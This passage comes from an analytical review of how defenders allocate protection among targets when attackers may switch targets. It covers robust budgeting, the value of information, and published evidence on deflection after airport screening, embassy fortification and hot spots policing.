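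Averaging experts' conflicting estimates of what an attacker values can lead to a much larger expected loss than keeping them separate. Suppose half the experts think the monument is worth 10 to the attacker and half think it is worth 4, while all agree that the plant is worth 6. A defender who averages the two views values the monument at 7 and spends about 0.45 on it and 0.35 on the plant. If the first group is right, the attacker chooses the monument and the expected loss is 22. If the second is right, the attacker chooses the plant and the expected loss is 65, so the average is about 43. A defender who keeps the two views separate spends 0.28 on the monument and 0.52 on the plant. The attacker then chooses the monument in both cases, and the expected loss is 29.

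### Planning for a range of values

A defender who distrusts the experts' probabilities can use ranges instead. Nikoofal and Zhuang do this in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information* (2012), mentioned earlier, where they look for a division of the budget that performs well even if the true values are unfavourable. Zhang, Reniers and Qiu take a similar approach to chemical plants in *Playing chemical plant protection game with distribution-free uncertainties*, because the attacker's side of such models is especially hard to estimate.

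In the running example, the unfavourable case is that the attacker values the monument as little as possible and the plant as much as possible. The defender does best to make the two targets equally attractive in that case. The monument is then more attractive than the plant for every other combination of values in the range, so the attack stays on the monument.

| True values within | Spent on the monument, plant | Highest expected loss within the range |
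|---|---|---|
| 0% of 10 and 6 | 0.55, 0.25 | 18 |
| 10% | 0.49, 0.31 | 20 |
| 25% | 0.40, 0.40 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.23, 0.57 | 31 |
| No limits known | 0.14, 0.66 | 34 |

The last row is the same division that a defender would choose if it assumed the attacker shared its valuations. That plan looked like a crude mistake, but it is also the most cautious one for a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's preferences. Learning about those preferences is worth at most 16, the difference between 34 and 18.

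Nikoofal and Zhuang's model includes two ideas from robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with such worst cases. The "price of robustness" is the extra loss that caution causes if the original estimates were right. In the running example, allowing for errors of 25 per cent raises the defender's loss by 6, from 18 to 24. The "budget of uncertainty" limits how many of the estimates can be badly wrong at once. If only one of the two values can be off by 25 per cent, the highest expected loss is about 21 instead of 24.

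The defender now has to estimate the ends of the range as carefully as the original values. A defender who allows for errors of 10 per cent is safe if the monument is worth 9 to the attacker and the plant 6.6. If the monument is worth 8.9 instead, the attack moves to the plant and the expected loss is 69. Only the division in the last row avoids this jump, because it makes the defender's expected loss the same at both targets.

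### What better information is worth

Nikoofal and Gümüs ask how much a government would gain by learning more about an attacker before it divides its budget among targets. A strategic attacker sees the defences and chooses the best target. A nonstrategic attacker attacks its favourite target regardless of the defences, but adjusts its effort to how well that target is protected. The government may be unsure which kind it faces, or which target a nonstrategic attacker prefers.

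In their numerical examples, knowing whether the attacker is strategic is generally worth more than knowing the preferred target, because the two kinds of attacker call for very different defences. The government should spread its protection against a strategic attacker so that all defended targets have the same expected damage, but concentrate on the preferred target against a nonstrategic one. Information is worth nothing if the government's beliefs already lead it to the right defence. The value of information first rises with the budget, because the government has more money to misallocate, and then falls to zero once it can afford to defend everything.

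However, the comparison is of little use for understanding harmful deflection, because the strategic attacker in the main model has the same valuations as the government, so information about that attacker's preferences is worth nothing by assumption. Nikoofal and Gümüs later allow a strategic attacker whose valuations of two targets may be the reverse of the government's. The government then always protects the target it values more, and protects the other only if its budget is large enough. They do not calculate what information is worth in that case.

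The running example can fill part of the gap. For the defender who thinks the monument is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4 to the attacker, the lowest expected loss without more information is 28.8. If the defender learns that the value is 10, it can switch to the division that loses 18. If it learns that the value is 4, its plan is already the best. The average loss with full information is 23.4, so the information is worth 5.4. To gain as much from protection alone, the defender would have to raise its budget from 0.8 to about 1.03 units.

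Now suppose the defender knows that the monument is worth 10, but thinks there is an even chance that the attacker will never switch from it. Without more information, the best plan is the usual one, which loses 18 either way. If the defender knew that the attacker could not switch, it could put everything at the monument and lose only 8. Learning whether the attacker can switch therefore has an even chance of saving 10, so it is worth 5 on average. Neither kind of information is clearly more valuable here.

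Wrongly assuming that the attacker cannot switch is much worse for the defender than wrongly assuming that it can. The first mistake leads to a loss of 100 instead of 18, and the second to a loss of 18 instead of 8. Wang reports that Shan and Zhuang (2013) also found that a defender loses less by assuming a fully strategic attacker than by assuming a nonstrategic one. Nikoofal and Gümüs argue that nonstrategic attackers exist, pointing out that New York and Boston, where the attacks of September 2001 took place or began, were among the cities that received the most homeland security grant money between 2000 and 2008. Most of that period came after the attacks, so the grants are weak evidence that the hijackers ignored existing defences.

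A defender can also learn from attacks. In *Target‐Hardening Decisions Based on Uncertain Multiattribute Terrorist Utility* (2011), the defender revises its beliefs about both the attribute weights and the unobserved attribute after each actual or attempted attack. How much the defender learns depends on the protection in place at the time. A defender who spends 0.28 on the monument and 0.52 on the plant expects an attack on the monument whether it is worth 10 or 4, so an attack there would not help that defender determine which value is right. In this case, the plan that protects best against uncertainty about the attacker also does the least to reduce that uncertainty.

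When Wang adds the attacker's capabilities to the model, a defender who is very unsure of those capabilities gains little from estimating the attacker's preferences precisely. Wang suggests that, in that case, agencies might collect intelligence on capabilities first.

### Testing the estimates against real groups

These methods usually rely on people who study attackers, because attackers will not agree to be interviewed. Wang describes a project in which the experts were graduate students who knew about terrorism and came from countries where support for it is relatively common. They ranked eight kinds of attack. For one student, Wang compared the values inferred from the rankings with those from direct questions about weights. Both methods put pneumonic plague, a dirty bomb and a blister agent at the bottom, but the rankings gave much higher values to nerve agents and airborne anthrax.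 Ranking only four of the attacks gave results close to those from ranking all eight. These comparisons show how consistent the student's answers were, but not whether a terrorist would give similar ones.

John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, came closer to a real test. They studied two animal rights groups that use civil disobedience and whose members were willing to talk. For each group, a research assistant built a model of its preferences from its publications and websites, without contacting anyone in the group. John and Rosoff then compared the model with one representative's answers.

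For the first group, the assistant and the representative worked independently. The assistant listed ten objectives and the representative six, covering much the same concerns. Four types of campaign appeared in both models, and the two sets of values for them had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With only four campaigns, two unrelated sets of values would show a correlation that high about one time in ten. The assistant rated pressure on companies and print advertisements highly, but the representative rated both low.

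The representative of the second group used the assistant's list of campaigns and scores, and supplied only the weights and attitudes to risk. The correlation between the two models was 0.59 for the weights and 0.58 for the resulting values of seven campaigns. Both models ranked a campaign against Antarctic whaling first, but they agreed little about the other six. Since both used the same scores, even this moderate agreement may make the method look more accurate than it is.

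Both models underestimated how much the groups valued media attention. The first group's representative gave it 41 per cent of the weight, while the assistant gave it 18 per cent. The second group's representative ranked it first, while the assistant had ranked the prevention of illegal killing first. Both representatives insisted that media attention was an end in itself. John and Rosoff suspect that most politically active groups care more about it than their publications suggest, since a group has little reason to say that it wants publicity.

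If terrorist groups are similar, analysts who rely on published statements will underestimate the appeal of famous targets. In the running example, this is the less harmful error. If the defender put the monument's value to the attacker at 7 instead of 10, the expected loss would be about 22 instead of 18. The same bias would be dangerous if losing the famous target would also hurt the defender most, because the defender would protect it too little.

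John and Rosoff used a small sample of two groups, with one representative each. They note that one member's view may differ more from the group's view than a model based on everything the group publishes. They compared the models with what the representatives told them, not with the campaigns the groups later ran.

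## Evidence from terrorism and crime

Interviews and published statements offer evidence of what attackers value, as does their behavior after a target becomes harder to hit. Records of past attacks can help show whether attackers change targets, whether the new attacks do more harm, and whether the extra harm occurs because attackers and defenders value targets differently. Most studies answer only the question of whether attackers change targets.

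In the running example, a complete record would show the attack moving from the monument to the chemical plant and the loss rising from 40 to 100. If only the protection had changed, that rise would also answer the third question, because it could not happen if the two sides' valuations were proportional. In practice, attacks may become deadlier whatever the defender does, because a new group with different aims appears or an existing one learns to build larger bombs.

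Economists usually call a change of target or method "substitution", and criminologists call it "displacement". Both words mean deflection, the term used in the earlier sections.

### Airport screening and hijackings

From January 1973, American airports searched passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. Time magazine reported that year that hijackers had seized no domestic airliners in the first five months. The economist William Landes studied American hijackings from 1961 to 1976 and found far fewer after airports installed metal detectors, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. But Landes counted only hijackings, so his result doesn't show what would-be hijackers did instead.

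Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined several kinds of attack together. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. Their method combines two standard statistical tools:

1. For each kind of attack, the model predicts the number in one quarter from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters.
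2. Each policy enters the model as a variable that changes when the policy takes effect.
3. The estimated effect of that variable is how far the policy moved each kind of attack from the level expected without it.

Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack are complements, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. Protecting against one can therefore reduce another, as the fall in diplomatic incidents suggests.

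Enders and Sandler expected terrorist groups to behave much like firms, economising on scarce resources and turning to similar attacks when one kind required more resources. The University of Alabama says that kidnappings and other hostage-taking replaced hijackings one for one, with no change in the total number of incidents.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven policy evaluations that were at least moderately rigorous. Five covered airport screening. The next table gives the averages Lum and colleagues calculated from those five. Most of these studies count attacks per quarter, but one counts them per month.

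| Kind of attack | Average change after screening | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to 1.00 |

Lum and colleagues conclude that the good and bad effects cancel out. The last row is weak evidence for this, because it averages the findings instead of adding up attacks. Suppose screening prevents 6 hijackings but causes 4 extra bombings and 4 extra kidnappings, for a net increase of 2 attacks. If two studies report the fall in hijackings and one study reports each of the increases, the average of the four findings is −1, a decrease. Lum and colleagues warn that they pooled the results only for illustration.

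There is fairly good evidence that other attacks rose as hijackings fell, but it is less clear that would-be hijackers carried them out. Some hijackers of the period were not terrorists, and someone who wanted a ransom or free passage to another country had little reason to assassinate a diplomat after airports installed metal detectors. Landes's figures include such hijackers, so part of the fall in hijackings may be due to deterring them, while a different group may have caused the rise in other attacks.

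Answering the second question requires a measure of harm. Lum and colleagues report that the attacks that increased included incidents in which people died or were wounded, but a count of deadly incidents does not give the number of deaths per attack, before or after the change. The pooled figures, taken at face value, imply that screening increased total harm if the average additional attack did more than 93 per cent as much harm as the average hijacking (6.25 divided by 6.75). That threshold could be anywhere from 32 to 239 per cent if the ends of the two confidence intervals are used instead.

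The harm from a hijacking is also hard to estimate. A government that assumed each prevented hijacking would have done as much harm as a typical one in the early 1970s would have left out the possibility of an attack like those of September 2001. Including that possibility makes screening look much more beneficial, even if screening moved most of the attacks elsewhere.

None of this answers the third question, because an attacker who valued targets the same way the government does would also have given up hijacking once it became hard enough. Mathews and Lowenberg cite Enders and Sandler's work as evidence that terrorists respond to incentives, and the work supports that claim better than it supports any claim about what terrorists want.

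CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, calls airport screening "promising" because it reduces hijackings. The rating is based only on hijackings, although the site also reports a rise in other attacks. The site notes that nearly all the data come from before 1989 and may not apply to airports today.

### From embassies to people outside them

The United States began strengthening its embassies in the mid-1970s. According to Enders and Sandler, this reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations in the long run. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers bypassed the buildings and went after officials outside them. There may have been fewer recorded incidents, but the harm to people increased.

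The shift from embassy sieges to assassinations comes closer to harmful deflection than the hijacking results do, because it concerns the damage as well as the target. Attackers who hold an embassy usually want to bargain, which gives them a reason to keep their hostages alive, while an assassin sets out to kill. Suppose ten sieges a year, averaging one death each, were replaced by six assassinations averaging two deaths each. Incidents would fall by 40 per cent, but deaths would rise from 10 to 12. In this invented example, a government that tracked only incidents could mistake a harmful change for a success.

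A plausible explanation is that terrorists and governments value attacks differently. A siege can bring days of publicity and a chance to free prisoners, so a group might prefer it to a killing that would hurt the government more. Fortification would then have pushed the group from sieges to killings, which do the government more harm relative to their value to the group. Enders and Sandler's counts cannot confirm this because they do not measure how much the group valued either kind of attack.

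Lum and colleagues are more sceptical about embassies. Across all the findings on embassy fortification and the protection of diplomats, they estimate an average change of −0.45 attacks per period (confidence interval −2.17 to 1.27), and they find no clear pattern in which kinds of attack rose or fell. Their average combines barricade missions, assassinations, hijackings and other outcomes, so a real shift from one to another could cancel out. Still, the results vary widely, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the embassy case alone.

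Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, studied a longer-term change in whom terrorists attack. They divided targets into officials, the military, businesses and private parties. They modeled attacks on each type as occurring at a steady average rate until some unknown date, then at a different rate until the next such date. They estimated the number and dates of these breaks from the data. This avoids a weakness of methods that set the break at a policy's start date, which may credit the policy with a change that began earlier.

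As governments strengthened other targets, terrorists came to prefer private parties. Brandt and Sandler report that authorities became more successful at stopping attacks on officials and the military, which gave terrorists a reason to attack businesses and private citizens. Terrorists also came to favour attacking people over property, whichever type of target they chose.

However, Brandt and Sandler link the breaks to several causes besides new security technology, including state sponsorship and the growing dominance of fundamentalist groups. They also believe that terrorists came to want more carnage. If so, attacks on crowds of private citizens might have increased even without new protection for officials. In the running example, if the plant's value to the attacker rose from 6 to 11, the attack would move there even with the monument unprotected. If the monument had also received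 new barriers at about the same time, an analyst who knew only about the barriers would blame them for the shift.

The end of the Cold War produced a similar pattern without any new barriers. Lum and colleagues cite results from a later study by Enders and Sandler, in which incidents without casualties became less frequent afterwards, while those with deaths or injuries became more frequent. A shift to more harmful attacks is therefore not enough to show that protection caused it.

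After the retaliatory US bombing of Libya in 1986, terrorist attacks rose in the short run by an average of about 15 per period, according to Lum and colleagues. The increase came mostly from threats, bombings and incidents without casualties, while attacks that take more resources, such as hijackings, increased less. Counting incidents would therefore overstate the harm from retaliation, though it would understate the harm from fortifying embassies. Enders and Sandler found that the raid and two tougher laws passed in 1984 had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

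### Crime near protected places

Crime is common enough for researchers to compare many protected places with similar unprotected ones. Much of this research is on hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets or blocks with the most crime. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed evaluations that also looked at crime in nearby areas. These evaluations can detect displacement or its opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime falls in places that received no extra policing.

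Suppose extra patrols reduce thefts in a hot spot from 100 to 70, while thefts in a similar area without extra patrols fall from 100 to 95. The patrols have then prevented about 25 thefts in the hot spot. If the surrounding streets also started with 100 thefts, they would now have about 95 if the patrols had not affected them. If they have 105, about 10 thefts have moved there, or 40 per cent of those prevented. If they have 90, the patrols have also prevented about 5 thefts there.

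The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises 65 studies, 27 of them randomised trials, containing 78 tests of the approach. Crime fell modestly in the hot spots, and the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there. Displacement also appears to be uncommon in programmes that cover areas larger than a hot spot.

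Extra patrols may also deter crime in the surrounding streets, because offenders may not know where the patrols end. Many crimes depend on a particular opportunity, such as an unlocked car on the way home, and an offender who misses it may not look for another. A terrorist group that has spent months preparing an attack has more reason to look for a second target, so the crime results may not apply to terrorism.

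A large experiment in Bogotá gave less encouraging results. In 2016, the city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, improved municipal services, both or neither. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found modest and uncertain reductions in crime on the treated streets, and evidence that crime moved to nearby ones. Their estimates rule out a fall in total crime of more than about 2 or 3 per cent.

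Most of the crime displaced in Bogotá was property crime, while homicides and rapes may have fallen by about 5 per cent across the city. One interpretation is that a police presence deters crimes of passion more easily than planned ones. If so, the offenders who moved were mostly thieves, and the crimes the patrols prevented outright were among the most serious. This would be the opposite of a shift to more damaging crimes, and a city could reasonably consider the patrols worthwhile even if total crime hardly changed. The evidence on violent crime is only suggestive, though, because homicides and rapes are much rarer than thefts.

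Most of this research measures movement from one place to another nearby, so it can miss offenders who travel further or turn to a different kind of crime. Those changes are the closest equivalent to an attacker abandoning a monument for a chemical plant. An apparent diffusion of benefits can even conceal them. Suppose patrols prevent 25 thefts in a hot spot and 15 in the surrounding streets, but some of the thieves turn to robbery and commit 10 robberies in those streets. Nearby crime falls by 5, so the benefits appear to have spread. But if a robbery does five times as much harm as a theft, the 10 robberies do as much harm as 50 thefts, which is more than the patrols prevented.

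### How small a shift can cancel the gain

The crime evidence supports the objection that defenders need not worry much about deflection, because most offenders give up or carry on as before when a target becomes harder to hit. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, raise a related doubt about terrorists. They cite research in Spain and Britain that found Islamist militants planned poorly, made many mistakes and learned slowly, and they argue that much of terrorists' targeting is effectively close to random.

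Attackers' choice of targets can look random to a defender trying to predict the next attack, even if the attackers have reasons of their own. The defender is uncertain about the attackers' preferences, but the attackers may still respond to barriers. Deflection disappears only if attackers would choose the same targets whatever the defender did.

Protection can be harmful even if only some attackers switch targets. Suppose that, over a long period, 100 attackers would each have struck the unprotected monument and caused a loss of 40, for a total of 4,000. New barriers deter all of them from attacking it. Some give up, and the others attack the unprotected plant, each causing a loss of 100. If 40 of them switch, the total loss is again 4,000. If more than 40 per cent switch, the defender is worse off than with no protection.

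When the protection drives every attacker away from the first target, the break-even share is the expected loss from an attack on that target before the protection, divided by the expected loss from an attack on the new target.

| Loss at the new target, relative to the old | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| the same | 100% |
| 2.5 times (the running example) | 40% |
| 10 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 1% |

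A finding of "no significant displacement" may not give the defender much reassurance. If a study estimates that 5 per cent of attacks moved, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, the result is consistent with no displacement but also with 15 per cent. Displacement of 15 per cent would make the protection harmful if attacks on the new target did ten times as much damage. For most crimes the new target is probably similar to the old one, such as another car or house, so partial displacement still leaves a clear gain. The concern is stronger where attacks on a few possible targets could cause exceptional losses.

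Analysts of aviation security use a different break-even calculation, which usually leaves deflection out. Stewart and Mueller calculate the benefit of a security measure by multiplying the yearly probability of a successful attack by the loss it would cause and by the share of that risk the measure removes. They then find the probability at which this benefit equals the measure's cost. They consider only attacks like those of September 2001, in which hijackers crash an airliner into a target. A secondary barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open is worth its cost if the probability of such an attack exceeds 0.5 per cent a year. Arming pilots is worth its cost if the probability exceeds 2 per cent. Air marshals, who cost far more, would be worthwhile only if there would otherwise be more than two successful attacks a year.

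Deflection raises these thresholds. If half the harm that the barrier prevents reappears in other attacks, the benefit is halved and the required probability doubles to 1 per cent. This would happen if, for example, a tenth of the attackers switched to something five times as damaging. If a fifth did, all of the harm would reappear, and no attack probability would justify the barrier. Stewart and Mueller note that stronger cockpit doors do little to stop bombs on aircraft, so attackers have other methods to choose from.

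Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan (2006), in *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?*, made a similar calculation for devices that divert heat-seeking missiles from airliners. They found that the devices could be worthwhile if the probability of an attack within ten years exceeded about 40 per cent, the economic loss exceeded about $75 billion and the devices cost less than about $15 billion. They left how terrorists would change tactics to further research.

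Their thresholds, a 40 per cent chance of losing $75 billion, imply an expected loss of $30 billion. Even if the devices stopped every missile attack, they would save only $15 billion more than they cost. That margin would disappear if half the attackers switched to an equally damaging method, or if a tenth switched to one five times as damaging.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Governments often introduce several measures around the same time. Lum and colleagues list airport screening in 1973, stronger embassy security in 1976 and a United Nations convention on crimes against diplomats in 1977. A rise in assassinations in the late 1970s could be a delayed effect of airport screening, a result of stronger embassy security or a sign that the convention had failed. Landes had to separate the effect of screening from the effects of longer prison sentences and a greater risk of being caught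 or killed.

Screening also began across the United States at once, so there were no similar American airports without it for comparison. Researchers have to compare the years before and after, and a quarterly series that begins in 1968 has only 20 observations before January 1973. If transnational terrorism was growing anyway, they may attribute some of that growth to the metal detectors and overestimate substitution.

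The timing of protection also makes its effect hard to measure. American airports adopted screening in response to a wave of hijackings. Such waves tend to subside, so some of the later fall in hijackings might have happened without screening. Random assignment solves this problem in studies of crime hot spots, because treated and untreated streets are equally likely to be at a temporary peak in crime. A government could also randomise some security measures, but Lum and colleagues expect officials to resist such experiments in counterterrorism.

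Researchers rarely see the plans that attackers abandon. Someone who gives up a hijacking and goes home leaves no record, and someone who moves to another plot may leave none if the police break it up. Researchers therefore know neither how many attackers left the first target nor how many chose another, which makes the share who switch hard to estimate. Data on transnational terrorism may also leave out an attacker who switches from a foreign embassy to a local police station, and the attacker would then seem to have been deterred.

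More studies of the same records do not solve these problems. Five of the seven evaluations that Lum and colleagues found rely mainly on versions of a single chronology of terrorist incidents, and several share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Official secrecy makes other data harder to collect, particularly on what protection was in place during each attack.

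The attacks that matter most for harmful deflection are the rarest. Suppose that protecting the monument doubles the average rate of catastrophic attacks on plants from one to two every twenty years. If such attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing none in twenty years is 37 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher. Twenty years without one would therefore be only weak evidence that the protection had done no harm, and few governments keep the same defences against the same enemies for that long.
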